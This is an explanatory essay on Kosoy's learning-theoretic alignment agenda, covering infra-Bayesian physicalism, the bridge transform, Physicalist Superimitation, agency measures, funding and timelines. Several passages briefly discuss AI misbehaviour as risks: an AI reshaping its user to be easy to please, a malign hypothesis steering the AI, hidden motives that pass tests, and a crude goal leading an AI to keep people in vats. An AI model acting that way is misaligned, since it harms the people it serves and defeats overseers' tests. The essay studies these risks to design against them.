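An agent that can't compute the Bayes-optimal policy may still be able to learn things about it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes metacognitive agents, which can run any program and observe its output, in addition to acting in the world. Kosoy assumes, as an approximation, that running most programs does no irreversible harm. The agent can then explore computations freely and use what it learns to plan, even though it can't explore the world freely.

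Suppose an agent in the corridor knows its 100 hypotheses but not the best plan. It can simulate a plan under each hypothesis in turn, which takes 100 short runs. If all the even-numbered points happen to be joined to one another, it may find that always pulling an odd-numbered lever where there is one gives at least a 50% chance of survival. The agent has then replaced a detailed prior with a coarser rule that is easy to plan with. This helps when the agent's beliefs happen to have a useful structure, but it can't get around NP-hardness, since some networks have no pattern to find.

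Kosoy also suggests that such an agent could hold all its beliefs about the world as programs. The hypothesis "the world is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior" is easy to state briefly, although nobody can compute what follows from it. If the world is computable, the agent can describe it exactly and is uncertain only about computations. Full knowledge of computations is uncomputable, so learning about them is always unrealizable. This is one reason to combine the idea with infra-Bayesianism.

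Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed, is the best-known theory of uncertainty about computations. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as theorems come in. Kosoy thinks it may have a role in her framework but names four shortcomings:

- It guarantees good beliefs, while an agent needs a guarantee about how much reward it will earn.
- Its guarantees hold only in the limit, without a useful rate. It also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which she expects to be astronomically inefficient, whereas a metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run.
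- It is not designed to be computationally feasible.
- It doesn't use what it learns to improve its own learning.

The agent could use the method for learning automata from chosen inputs and counterexamples to choose its programs well. Suppose an unknown program outputs "yes" if the number of 1s in its input is divisible by 3, and "no" otherwise. The learner tries the empty string and gets "yes", then tries 1 and 11 and gets "no" both times. Its simplest guess is a two-state machine that outputs "no" forever after the first 1. The string 111 is a counterexample, because the program outputs "yes" for it. This shows that 1 and 11 must lead to different states, since adding another 1 gives "no" after 1 but "yes" after 11. The learner's next guess has three states and is correct.

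The agent must find counterexamples itself, and it often can. If a guess is often wrong, testing it on a few thousand random inputs will almost certainly reveal an error. For planning, the guess would be a simplified model of the agent's own prior, with a claim about how much reward the resulting plan will earn. The agent could simulate the plan under the full prior, and a shortfall in reward would show that the model is wrong. Kosoy leaves open how to turn a shortfall into a specific counterexample, and whether the whole procedure works.

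The number of queries still grows with the number of states, not with the length of the description. Running programs also takes time. A surgeon's patient or an adversary won't wait for the agent to finish its simulations, so a late decision can be a trap too.

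## Could Physicalist Superimitation be computed?

An agent that runs programs to plan still sees the world as a stream of its own observations. In infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), which Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy developed, a hypothesis describes the whole universe from outside, and the agent is one of the programs that the universe may or may not be running. Kosoy's alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation (PSI), uses this theory to identify the person it should help. She has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism and the protocol Computational Superimitation.

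The outside view changes which hypotheses count as simple. "When every pixel of the camera goes black, the laws of physics change" is a short rule about a camera signal, so an agent that describes only its own inputs takes it fairly seriously. The same rule is extremely long when written in terms of particles, because it has to describe the camera. An IBP agent therefore gives it almost no weight, and can cover its camera without worrying that the laws of physics will change.

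### Which programs a universe runs

Suppose a program outputs 1 if a certain huge number is prime and 0 if it isn't. To test whether a universe runs this program, imagine that the program's output were different. If the universe would then have to look different, something in it depends on the output, so the program is running somewhere in that universe.

An IBP hypothesis is a credal set of joint distributions over the output $y$ and the physical state $x$. If the screen is wired to a computer that runs the program, it shows "prime" when $y=1$ and "not prime" when $y=0$. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output, so the hypothesis contains every distribution over (0, not prime) and (1, prime). If the screen is broken, it stays blank for either output, and the hypothesis contains every distribution over (0, blank) and (1, blank).

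The bridge transform adds another item, $\alpha$, which is the set of outputs that the physical facts leave open. If $\alpha=\{0,1\}$, the universe isn't running the program. If $\alpha=\{1\}$, the universe has run it and the result was 1. A distribution over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ belongs to the transform if it meets two conditions:

1. The output $y$ is always in $\alpha$.
2. Take any function $s$ that turns outputs into other outputs. Change $y$ to $s(y)$ in every triple, and delete the triples where $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$. The hypothesis must still allow the resulting distribution over $y$ and $x$.

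Deleting triples leaves probabilities that add up to less than 1, so IBP's sets also contain scaled-down versions of their distributions.

For the wired screen, the triple $(1,\{0,1\},\text{prime})$ describes a universe that isn't running the program. Changing the output to 0 gives a screen that shows "prime" when the number isn't prime, which the hypothesis doesn't allow, so the triple fails. The triple $(1,\{1\},\text{prime})$ passes because an output of 0 is outside $\{1\}$ and condition 2 deletes it. The wired universe must therefore be running the program. For the broken screen, changing the output gives (0, blank), which the hypothesis allows, so that universe need not be running it.

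Suppose instead that the screen shows the right answer with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. One can describe it as a device that tosses a coin 40% of the time and runs the program the other 60%. Appel and Kosoy prove that this holds in general. If $\phi(0)$ and $\phi(1)$ are the distributions of the physical state for the two outputs, the probability that the universe is not running the program can be at most

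$$1-d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\phi(0),\phi(1)\big)$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Here it is 0.6, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.6.

A universe can contain a fact about the outputs of two programs without containing either output. Suppose the screen shows only whether the two outputs are equal. If it shows "equal", then $\alpha=\{00,11\}$, because the outputs could both be 0 or both be 1.

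The test fails if a hypothesis is a single distribution. Suppose an ordinary Bayesian is certain that the output is 1 and that the screen is blank. Changing the output to 0 contradicts the hypothesis, so the program seems to be running even though nothing depends on its output. A 50–50 distribution doesn't help, because the function that sets every output to 0 raises the probability of 0 from one half to one, which the hypothesis doesn't allow either. By this test, nearly every universe would be running every program. An agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own future actions, because otherwise it can't consistently suppose that it acts differently.

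An IBP agent evaluates a policy by supposing that its own code follows the policy on every real history, meaning every history in which the universe ran the agent's code at each earlier step. It then finds the largest expected loss that the transform allows for each policy and picks the policy for which this loss is smallest.

For a finite list of programs, all of this is computable in principle. With $r$ programs that each output one bit, there are $2^r$ combinations of outputs and $2^{2^r}$ possible sets $\alpha$. Two programs give 4 combinations and 16 sets. Ten programs give 1,024 combinations and about $10^{308}$ sets, and condition 2 covers more than $10^{3000}$ functions $s$. The list must also include the agent's own code applied to every possible history. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, that is hundreds of billions of programs for 20 steps.

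Kosoy has sketched a more compact way to write such beliefs. A short program decides whether another combination of outputs $y'$ belongs to $\alpha$ by comparing what particular programs output under $y$ and under $y'$. It may exclude $y'$ only if it finds a difference. For the wired screen, one comparison is enough. But the agent still has to find the worst case over everything the hypothesis allows, and no one has shown how to do that quickly for a rich class of hypotheses.

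### Computations that an agent could not object to

For the broken screen, the transform contains $(1,\{0,1\},\text{blank})$ but also $(1,\{1\},\text{blank})$, which means the program may be running somewhere out of sight. In general, if the transform allows a set $\alpha$, it also allows every smaller set that still contains $y$. Appel and Kosoy justify this by noting that a closer look at the world might reveal some small-scale feature that depends on the program.

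If an agent judges by the worst case and dislikes a program, the worst case is roughly that the program is running whatever the agent does, so the dislike can't affect its choices. The theory therefore accepts only goals under which running more computations is never worse, which Appel and Kosoy call the monotonicity principle. Suppose an agent cares only about its own experience, which can be of a red room or a green one. It may prefer red to green, but it must rate having both experiences at least as highly as having one, and having one at least as highly as having none. Death is then its worst possible outcome. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of the universe, and creating another world, however miserable, could never make things worse.

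In Marcus Ogren's 2025 write-up of the version without this restriction, the bridge transform is conservative. It keeps only the distributions in which $\alpha$ is as large as condition 2 allows, along with those needed to keep the set consistent. A program then counts as running only if the hypothesis requires it to run. For the broken screen, the transform keeps $(1,\{0,1\},\text{blank})$ and drops $(1,\{1\},\text{blank})$. For the noisy screen, the program runs with probability exactly 0.6 instead of at least 0.6. An agent can now prefer that the universe not run some program, and act on that preference.

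The repair matters for PSI because many people regard some lives as worse than no life, and an AI bound by the monotonicity principle could not represent that view. Kosoy calls monotonicity by far the biggest problem the framework had. She thinks one effect of it remains after the repair, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can't become confident that it isn't. The conservative version also requires more computation, because the agent has to find the largest sets as well as the allowed ones.

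### What PSI asks an AI to do

Superimitation means pursuing the same goals as another agent, but much better. Suppose a gardener sometimes drowns her seedlings by overwatering them. An AI that copied her would drown them too, but a superimitator would infer that she wants healthy plants and water them properly.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets out the protocol as a series of steps:

1. For each hypothesis in the AI's prior, find all the agents.
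2. Identify the user among them. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
3. Infer the user's utility function, which assigns a number to every way that things could turn out.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over the prior, counting in each hypothesis the utility of that hypothesis's user.
5. Optionally, infer the beliefs of each candidate user as well, and let the candidates bargain.

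### Finding the agents

To find the agents, the AI needs to know which programs a universe runs, which the bridge transform supplies, and which of these count as agents. For the latter Kosoy proposes the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. It gives a policy $\pi$ the score

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\left(\min_{\pi':\;\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\right)$$

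Here $U$ is a utility function, $M$ is a programming language, and $\zeta_M$ is the Solomonoff prior for that language. The $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The minimum is over policies $\pi'$ that achieve $U$ at least as well as $\pi$ does. A policy scores highly if it achieves some simple goal so well that only long programs could do as well.

Suppose a goal takes 500 bits to describe, and no program shorter than 20,000 bits achieves it as well as the policy does. The policy's score is then at least about 19,500 bits. A rock scores about zero, since "do nothing" is a very short program that does as well as the rock at any goal. Inventing the goal "behave exactly like this rock" doesn't turn the rock into an agent, because the goal's description is about as long as the behaviour's, and the two terms cancel. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann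 have argued that behaviour alone can't reveal an agent's goals, because one can always invent a goal that fits. Kosoy answers them with the penalty for complicated goals.

This definition is precise but uncomputable. No program can calculate $K$ or the Solomonoff prior in general, for the same reason AIXI is uncomputable, and the maximum is over infinitely many goals and languages. Even a version with a time limit would have to show that no shorter policy does as well, and there are more than $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits.

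The formula also gives the wrong scores to many of the agents one would want to find, because it ignores running time. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end is only a few thousand bits long, though it would never finish in practice. Since this program plays at least as well as a grandmaster, the formula implies that a grandmaster's chess requires at most those few thousand bits. One reader made a general form of this objection, showing that a policy that optimises a goal extremely well by brute force might still get a small score. Kosoy replied that she was well aware of this and regards the formula as a toy model. A realistic version would use a complexity measure that accounts for running time, ideally one based on the frugal universal prior, which nobody has found.

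Some measures of agency can be computed. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues define one for causal models and MDPs, adapting a method from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour. They give algorithms for it and run them on small examples. Their measure scores how well a policy fits a known utility function or a class of candidates. But someone has to supply the model, including which variables are the agent's decisions, while PSI's AI would have to work this out for every program in every hypothesis.

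For a person, it is unclear even what counts as an input or an output. The inputs could be the light on the retina or the signals entering the cortex, and the outputs could be muscle movements or earlier signals in the brain. Kosoy hopes the theory will settle such questions. She suspects that a version for agents that reason about their own computations would count some of a person's inner thoughts as inputs and outputs, but says she doesn't know how it would turn out for real people.

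### Finding the user

A universe that contains the user also contains other people, animals and perhaps other AIs, and the AI must not serve the wrong one. Kosoy's proposal uses causal influence to tell them apart. In IBP, one agent influences another if changing the output of the first agent's program would change which inputs the second agent's program receives, or whether the universe runs the second program at all.

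Suppose the AI starts up in a room with its user. She reads what it prints on a terminal, and it watches her through a camera, so each affects what the other sees. In the AI's first minutes, no other agent has such a short and tight causal loop with it, so the AI should pick her as its user.

Kosoy's earlier version of the protocol, PreDCA, looked for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. It then kept only those that were close to the AI at start-up and had an agency score in the range expected for humans. The range was meant to exclude a distant superintelligence that might otherwise be mistaken for the user.

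The AI serves the goals the user had before the AI began to influence her. Otherwise it could score well by changing her into someone who is easy to please. Under the hypothesis, she is a program, so the AI can consider what that program would output in situations that never arose, as well as what she actually did. It still has to choose between programs that agree on her past behavior but differ elsewhere, and Kosoy suggests picking the simplest.

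The tightness of a loop and the threshold for agency are still undefined. If the threshold were too low, a fly in the room could count as a user, and the AI would either serve it or discard the hypothesis for having two users. A bounded version would also need a way to test influence without trying every alternative policy of every agent. Kosoy says IBP "seems" to have a natural notion of cause because it is computational throughout, but she hasn't proved that the loop picks out the right person.

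### Inferring what the user wants

The obvious candidates for the user's utility function are the ones that give the highest value in the formula for $g$. PreDCA also turned the idea into a probability for each goal:

$$\Pr[U]\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{p(U)}$$

where $p(U)$ is the probability that a random policy achieves $U$ at least as well as the user does. Suppose "healthy plants" takes 100 bits to describe, and a random policy does as well as the gardener with probability $2^{-150}$. The goal's weight is $2^{50}$. The goal "make exactly the movements that she makes" takes 400 bits, and a random policy succeeds with probability about $2^{-400}$, which gives a weight of 1. The AI therefore favours healthy plants by a factor of about $10^{15}$.

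The random policies must come from a distribution that favours simple ones. If every sequence of actions were equally likely, the chance of matching all the gardener's movements would fall with each movement, while the description of the goal stayed at 400 bits, so the goal of copying her would eventually win. Estimating a probability of $2^{-150}$ by drawing random policies would also be impractical, since it would take around $10^{45}$ draws.

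Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is perfectly optimal for two computable goals, the goals are essentially the same. The conjecture as she first stated it is false, though other versions may be true. Even a true version would cover only perfect agents, and the user of a superimitator must be imperfect, or there would be nothing to improve. For a real person, errors in the inferred goal could cancel the benefit of pursuing it more competently. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that the AI's advantage should be computing power, so that it can run computations that the user can't, or run them faster. That would explain how the AI could do better with the same goals, but not how large the error in the inferred goals would be.

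One reader raised a different worry, that simplicity may favour a crude version of what people want. Suppose a goal defined by certain chemicals in the brain takes 1,000 bits to describe, and real human flourishing takes 10,000. An ordinary person's behaviour serves both about equally well, so the formula favours the chemical goal, and an AI that pursued it might keep everyone in a vat. The objection is strongest if the AI learns only from ordinary behaviour. PSI uses the person's whole policy, including what she would do if someone offered her the vat, and a person who would refuse it does badly at the chemical goal. That helps only if the AI can predict her answer, and if her refusal counts against the chemical goal by more than its 9,000-bit advantage in simplicity.

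### Acting on it, and bargaining

Once the AI has a utility function for each hypothesis, it still has to choose a policy. This is Bayesian planning in a world with traps, which is NP-hard even for small, explicitly listed environments. PSI's version is harder because each hypothesis is a set of distributions over computations, and the user's goals may differ between hypotheses.

The simple version of this step adds up the utilities of different candidate users, weighted by the prior. Kosoy thinks this is probably not the best way to combine them, since it doesn't allow for deals between candidates. In the optional step, the AI infers each candidate's beliefs and finds the Nash bargain, which is the policy that maximises the product of the candidates' gains over the previously chosen policy. Suppose that earlier policy is worth 0.4 to each of two candidates. A policy worth 0.9 to one and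 0.5 to the other has a product of $0.5\times0.1=0.05$, while one worth 0.7 to both has a product of $0.3\times0.3=0.09$, so the AI picks the second. Most of the computation goes into working out what each policy is worth to each candidate, since finding the bargain from those values is easy.

### A definition is not an algorithm

Kosoy says that the steps specify the function the AI should optimise, not the procedure for optimising it. The AI would not go through its hypotheses one by one, list the agents in each and calculate their scores.

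Many things that look impossible to compute from their definitions can be computed with a shortcut. A navigation system, for example, finds the shortest of an astronomical number of routes between two towns without listing them all. Kosoy's example is learning in small MDPs, where a fast algorithm comes close to Bayes-optimal behaviour without tracking every hypothesis or calculating the exact update. She hopes that some feasible algorithm will approximate PSI in the same way, but says that its details are unknown and that researchers can only begin to describe them after much more work on the foundations.

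But MAX-CUT also has a short definition, and nobody expects a fast exact algorithm for it. Whether PSI is more like the shortest route or more like MAX-CUT depends on the class of hypotheses. Where researchers have found fast learners, the problem had a structure that made them possible, such as when the actions and outcomes form balls or the sequences have short straight-line programs. Nobody has yet stated PSI for a class as definite as those, which a theorem about its running time would require.

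When a newcomer asked how a physical computer could use a quantity like $K$, which no program can calculate, another reader answered that the AI would make increasingly well-informed guesses, much as one can estimate how likely a mathematical statement is to be true without proving it. This is reasonable when a small error in the quantity changes a decision only slightly. But the AI picks its user by comparing a score with a threshold, so a small error near the threshold could make it recognise a different agent, or none.

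Kosoy also allows that PSI may need more resources to run than an AI that ignores the user's goals. The function to be optimised has an unusual structure, and designers may have to adjust the prior to deal with traps and with harmful side effects of running computations. She doesn't know whether the extra resources needed would be small, or whether a large increase is unavoidable.

### Would the AI and its user believe the same things?

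Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI takes these beliefs as its starting point, so it will reach better conclusions than the user if it sees more evidence.

Inner misalignment comes in through the part about beliefs. If the AI's starting beliefs differ too much from the user's, it may settle on a hypothesis that she would never have accepted, possibly a malign one that contains an agent trying to steer the AI. Kosoy's argument that this won't happen depends on the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which is that two IBP agents in the same universe will come to hold similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and see mostly the same evidence. IBP has no general rule for updating beliefs, so "similar beliefs" here means roughly that the agents behave as if they believed similar things.

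Ordinary agents can disagree even if they use the same formula for their priors, since each prior is about the agent's own inputs. Suppose Alice is very influential and Bob isn't. Alice may suspect that she lives in a simulation, because she thinks someone would have a motive to simulate her. Bob has less reason to suspect this, and if he does, he imagines simulators who are interested in Bob. Two IBP agents don't have this problem. Alice watches Bob closely, so a simulation good enough to fool her must also run Bob. Bob identifies himself with his program wherever it runs, so he counts that simulation among the places he might be, and he and Alice give it similar weight.

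In PSI, Alice is the AI and Bob is the user. Simulators might try to save effort by running only a crude copy of the user, which the user would not recognise as themselves. Kosoy doubts this could work, because the copy would have to be good enough for the AI not to notice, but suggests that the agent detector could also accept crude copies.

Nobody has proved the conjecture or stated it formally. It assumes that the user's prior resembles the AI's. If the two priors measure simplicity in different languages, and translating between the languages takes 100 bits, the initial weights they give a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to $2^{100}$. Evidence can eventually overcome that gap, but in a world with traps the AI may have to act before then.

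The conjecture also requires the user to be an IBP agent, and people may not be. If they see the world from their own point of view, Kosoy suggests building a "transcartesian" agent, an AI whose hypotheses give a special place to the user instead of to itself. Each hypothesis would include a rule that translates the physical state into what the user sees and does. Such an AI might come to believe it is in a simulation, but only if the same evidence would convince the user. The extra rule would make its hypotheses longer, so the AI would need more data to learn them.

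### Simulator, Learner and Controller

Kosoy later outlined an agent that is the nearest thing to an algorithm for any of this. She divides it into three modules:

- The Simulator is a general-purpose computer that runs whatever computations it receives, such as rough simulations of possible plans.
- The Learner decides which computations to run, sees the results, and writes a program.
- The Controller runs that program, and is the only module connected to the outside world.

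The agent trains for a time $\tau$, during which the Learner interacts with the Simulator and receives no observations from the world. Then the Controller takes over. In the greenhouse, the Learner would try watering schedules in simulation, and the Controller would follow the best one the Learner found, including its instructions for what to do if the soil turns out to drain badly.

Like the metacognitive agents described earlier, the Learner learns only about mathematics, and its prior about the physical universe is fixed in advance, so a bad schedule kills only simulated plants.

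Kosoy's condition on the Learner compares its results with the best it could have done, over all training times up to $N$. In simplified form,

$$\sum_{\tau<N}\ell(\tau)\;\le\;\sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\ell^{*}(\tau)+p(\tau)\,\epsilon(\Theta,N)\Big)$$

where $\ell(\tau)$ is the agent's worst-case expected loss after training for time $\tau$, and $\ell^{*}(\tau)$ is the loss it would have had with the best choice at that point. The factor $p(\tau)$ is the highest probability that the universe contains a copy of the agent that has trained in this way, and $\Theta$ is the Learner's hypothesis about mathematics. The function $\epsilon$ must shrink to zero as $N$ grows. The condition judges each training time separately, so the Learner never has to sacrifice results at one time for better ones later.

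The Learner also has to pick its experiments at random. If it always tested a plan on the same simulated days of weather, then in the worst case the plan would work on those days and fail on all others. With random tests, about 10,000 simulated runs are enough to estimate a plan's average reward to within about 0.01, if rewards are between 0 and 1.

For a greenhouse, 10,000 runs might take a few seconds. For PSI, a run may have to include how the user would respond, and there are far too many possible plans to test each one. The Learner would need to generalise from a few experiments to many plans, but Kosoy only sketches a requirement that a learning algorithm should meet, not the algorithm itself. She also gives no formula for $\epsilon$, though she expects it to depend on the length of the true hypothesis and the time needed to run the computations that would test it.

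The sketch also assumes a great deal of computing power. Kosoy assumes that the Simulator can run any program, and that every program that eventually stops runs fast once $\tau$ is large enough. But a program that stops after $2^{100}$ steps would take about 40,000 years at $10^{18}$ steps per second. She also assumes that running a simulation has no effects worth counting, so the Learner would ignore any suffering inside a detailed simulation of a person. The Controller's program does count such effects when it acts.

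The sketch takes a loss function as input, so PSI would still have to supply one. That loss function would have to contain the definitions of agent, user and goal, and the Learner could estimate their values only by running more programs.

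## How would the agenda get from theorems to a working system?

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* ends with a rough plan for building a system based on PSI, assuming PSI is the right approach. Researchers would first find fairly good solutions to the agenda's five problems, from limited computation to recognising agents. They would then write PSI as a precise model and make its assumptions more realistic. Meanwhile, specialists in other fields would answer the questions that can't be answered mathematically, perhaps including what counts as an input to a human brain. Finally, engineers would build the system.

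Kosoy calls work on PSI "at best second priority" until the foundations are much further along. The theory should also help people analyse other protocols, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, so it would still be useful if PSI failed.

### From an informal model to a realistic one

Kosoy expects the model of PSI to pass through three phases. The first is an informal model, which borrows mathematical ideas without being fully rigorous. PSI was in this phase in 2023 and still is, since nobody has defined, for example, how tight a causal loop must be to pick out the user. The second is a toy model, which is rigorous but makes completely unrealistic assumptions. Researchers can prove things about it, including whether the AI is aligned, and then weaken the assumptions one at a time. The third is a semi-realistic model, which someone could conceivably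 use to build the system in a utopian scenario, such as Kosoy's example of a world where all capability research has stopped and there are 100 years to bootstrap the AI. In this phase, researchers would also learn which properties of the model are crucial to alignment.

Computing power is one of the assumptions to weaken in the toy phase. She suggests demanding, in this order:

1. that the model be computable, or not even that;
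2. that it run in polynomial space in the length of a hypothesis's description, or in polynomial time in the number of the hypothesis's states;
3. that it run in polynomial time in the length of the description.

Polynomial space limits memory but not time. A planner that tests every possible 100-bit plan only needs to remember the current plan and the best one so far, which takes a few hundred bits, but at a billion plans per second it would run for 40 trillion years. Polynomial time in the number of states is enough for a greenhouse, but only the last demand fits a planner for the room with 100 objects.

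A model could meet the last demand and still be a toy, for instance by assuming a world without traps.

### How far the results of 2024 to 2026 have come

The agenda's separate learning problems can be placed on this ladder, as can one related result from outside the agenda, but PSI itself cannot be placed until it has a rigorous model.

| Problem | Latest result | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
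| Robust bandits with general linear equations | Kosoy's 2024 thesis | Unlimited |
| Robust MDPs | Appel and Kosoy | Unlimited, or polynomial in the number of states if the learner sees the adversary's move |
| Predictions that leave something open | *Ambiguous Online Learning* | Unlimited, since the learner goes through every hypothesis |
| Small problems without states, such as Newcomb's | Aryal and colleagues | Computable, and fast only for short lists of policies and beliefs |
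| Worst case over several environments, limited number of steps | *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* | Polynomial space |
| Planning in compositional polytope MDPs | Kosoy's outline | Polynomial time in description length |
| Robust bandits with balls of actions and outcomes | Kosoy and Pathak | Polynomial time in description length |
| Sequences with short straight-line programs | *Stringological sequence prediction I* | Nearly linear time for highly compressible sequences |

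None of the last three results covers a whole agent. The polytope result is only about planning, the bandit learner has no states to track, and the sequence predictor takes no actions. Kosoy also warns that if several research directions succeed, someone will still have to merge them into one theory. For instance, the bandit learner depends on the geometry of balls and the sequence predictor depends on repeated strings, and there is no obvious way to run one inside the other.

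Other work since 2023 has broadened the theory without making its algorithms faster. Gergely Szűcs interpreted quantum mechanics with infra-Bayesian physicalism, and Hanna Gabor proposed "infra-Bayesian haggling", which Kosoy considers the most promising approach to systems of several agents. In a later review of her own overview, Kosoy described the search for a frugal language as "still very much open".

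### What the finished system might be

Kosoy allows a wide range of final products. At one end, engineers implement an algorithm with proved guarantees and then formally verify the production code, meaning that a computer checks a proof that the code has those guarantees. At the other end, the algorithm follows the formal model only loosely, and its designers use their understanding of the theory to argue convincingly that the differences don't matter. Such a system may not keep the guarantees. The final system might or might not look like deep learning, depending mostly on how researchers solve the problem of limited computation.

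The verified version of the greenhouse controller would come with a proof that its regret stays below a stated limit whenever the soil matches one of its tables. Someone would still have to measure the soil to check that it does. Kosoy expects this kind of checking to take a lot of engineering work at either end of the range.

Her *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023) adds a testing procedure. Society stops as much other work on AI capabilities as it can. Researchers develop the theory until they can propose a protocol with high confidence, then design experiments that would do little harm if the theory were wrong. If an experiment reveals a problem, they return to the theory. Otherwise they try something slightly more ambitious, until they are ready to deploy a defensive AI.

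She contrasts this with the approach that safety-conscious AI companies describe, which is to find a more capable design by any means, align it, test it and repeat. She has three objections. Knowledge of the new design may leak before anyone has aligned it. Nobody has tools that reliably detect an unintended motive inside an AI's reasoning, so passing a test proves little. And a sudden advance may make earlier alignment methods useless.

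Theoretical results can also advance AI capabilities. A frugal universal prior would come with a fast, general learning algorithm, which any AI company would want. Kosoy answers that theorists should try to leave results with direct capability applications until last, and that turning a theorem into a dangerous system usually takes extra work. The first point is hard to reconcile with her plan, which starts with the foundations, including the frugal prior.

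### People and money

Most of this work falls to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a very small group registered in Delaware. Kosoy asked for money on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, to hire a third researcher for about a year, and described the existing team as herself and Alexander Appel. The request raised nothing. She gave CORAL's spending over the previous year as about \$400,000. The money came from the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

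The October 2026 paper on robust bandits lists ARIA and Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco funder, as supporters. It also lists Vinayak Pathak as a member of CORAL, so the group has gained a researcher despite the failed request.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports total funding of £27 million for the institute's Alignment Project, more than 80 times what CORAL spent that year.

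Kosoy thinks the agenda could absorb many more people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a research programme doesn't speed it up much. She disagrees about her own programme, because it has many open problems that people can work on in parallel. Her 2023 overview has 18 numbered research directions, some with several parts, and in her later review she said that the shortage of competent researchers was still the bottleneck. Funding is only part of the difficulty. Among the ways that hiring a third researcher could fail, she listed not finding anyone suitable and hiring someone who turned out not to be skilled enough.

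### Kosoy's doubt about time

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that the work would lead to a solution to alignment but found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time. She thought progress had been good for the hours people had put in and that no obstacle had yet cast doubt on the whole project, but most of the work was still to come. The article ends with "See you all in 2028!" and a footnote that reads "I hope...".

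In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* (2023), Petillo asked Kosoy how long researchers have. She said that some people expected artificial general intelligence within ten years, which she found "a little extreme", and guessed that AI would not pose an existential risk for multiple decades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had funded her, had instead moved into policy work because its leaders believed there was no time left to develop a theory. Kosoy replied that regulation can only buy time, and that people would still need to use that time for something, which for her is developing the theory.

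Her view that theory is worth doing "in practically any world" is easier to defend than her timeline. If dangerous AI is decades away, a small group might finish the theory in time. If it is a few years away, the theory will almost certainly not be ready at the present pace, and the plan needs either a long pause in AI development or much faster research. *AI Alignment Metastrategy* names unaligned AI arriving first as the main way the plan can fail, and says there is "a long way to go" before the theory is good enough to start testing.

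### What AI did for the 2026 proofs

Faster research has become more plausible, partly because of CORAL's own experience. Kosoy and Pathak report that their paper came out of a few months of work, with many brainstorming sessions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6. They proved the NP-hardness results and the first learner's regret bound, of order $T^{2/3}$, mostly by themselves, with some help from the models in finding literature. They then gave GPT-6 Astra their notes, and it improved the bound to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

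This closed the gap to the known lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. It was a favourable case for an AI system because the lower bound gave it an exact target and the notes already contained a working algorithm with a known weakness. People had chosen the problem, the class of hypotheses and the idea of storing knowledge as an ellipsoid. The only account of who did what comes from Kosoy and Pathak themselves, and it doesn't separate Astra's ideas from those already in the notes.

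AI systems also wrote much of the paper's appendix. Kosoy and Pathak gave them detailed writing guidelines and notes containing the proofs, then corrected the drafts over many rounds.

### Would automated research rescue the agenda or bypass it?

The most concrete date comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the outcome. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century. The report's definition requires such a system to beat nearly all professionals at almost all non-physical work. The two dates are compatible because an automated AI researcher could arrive much earlier than a system that meets this broader definition.

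Mathematical theory might be automated a little later than experimental work. David Demitri Africa tentatively estimates a lag of 6 to 12 months for well-defined mathematical and theoretical tasks. If OpenAI met its target and his estimate held, automated theorists would arrive between September 2028 and March 2029. But he based his estimate on scores that are now out of date. The best models then solved about half of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of hard research-style problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 98% on the fourth and hardest tier. The lag may therefore have shrunk or disappeared, at least for problems with a definite answer.

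Even a short lag between AI automating capabilities research and AI automating advanced theory could matter. *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that it can be hard to tell whether an automated researcher's work is any good, and that this slows down capabilities research as well as alignment research. That is somewhat reassuring, since companies will put a lot of effort into solving the problem. But the essay also considers the possibility that AI systems automate capabilities research well before they automate the rest of science. By the time they can do advanced theory such as CORAL's, AI may already be improving so fast that there is too little time left to use the results.

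The agenda's supporters see automation as an opportunity, and many of Kosoy's open problems are ready to hand to an automated researcher. For example, she gives several similar definitions of the agency score $g$ and asks whether they always agree up to a constant. She also asks whether a policy that a small finite-state machine can carry out can reach the highest score that its size allows. An automated researcher could work on either question without further instructions. People can check a proof even if they don't trust the system that wrote it, which is much harder to do with an informal argument that an AI is safe.

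Another reviewer thinks safety research in the AIXI setting is overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating research, but finds Kosoy's agenda surprisingly well suited to future AI capabilities. One reason to agree with the first view is that research on existing models produces results even without the theory. An automated researcher could test a thousand training methods on today's systems and keep the best one, whereas PSI might still lack an algorithm after many of Kosoy's open problems were solved, if the frugal prior wasn't among them.

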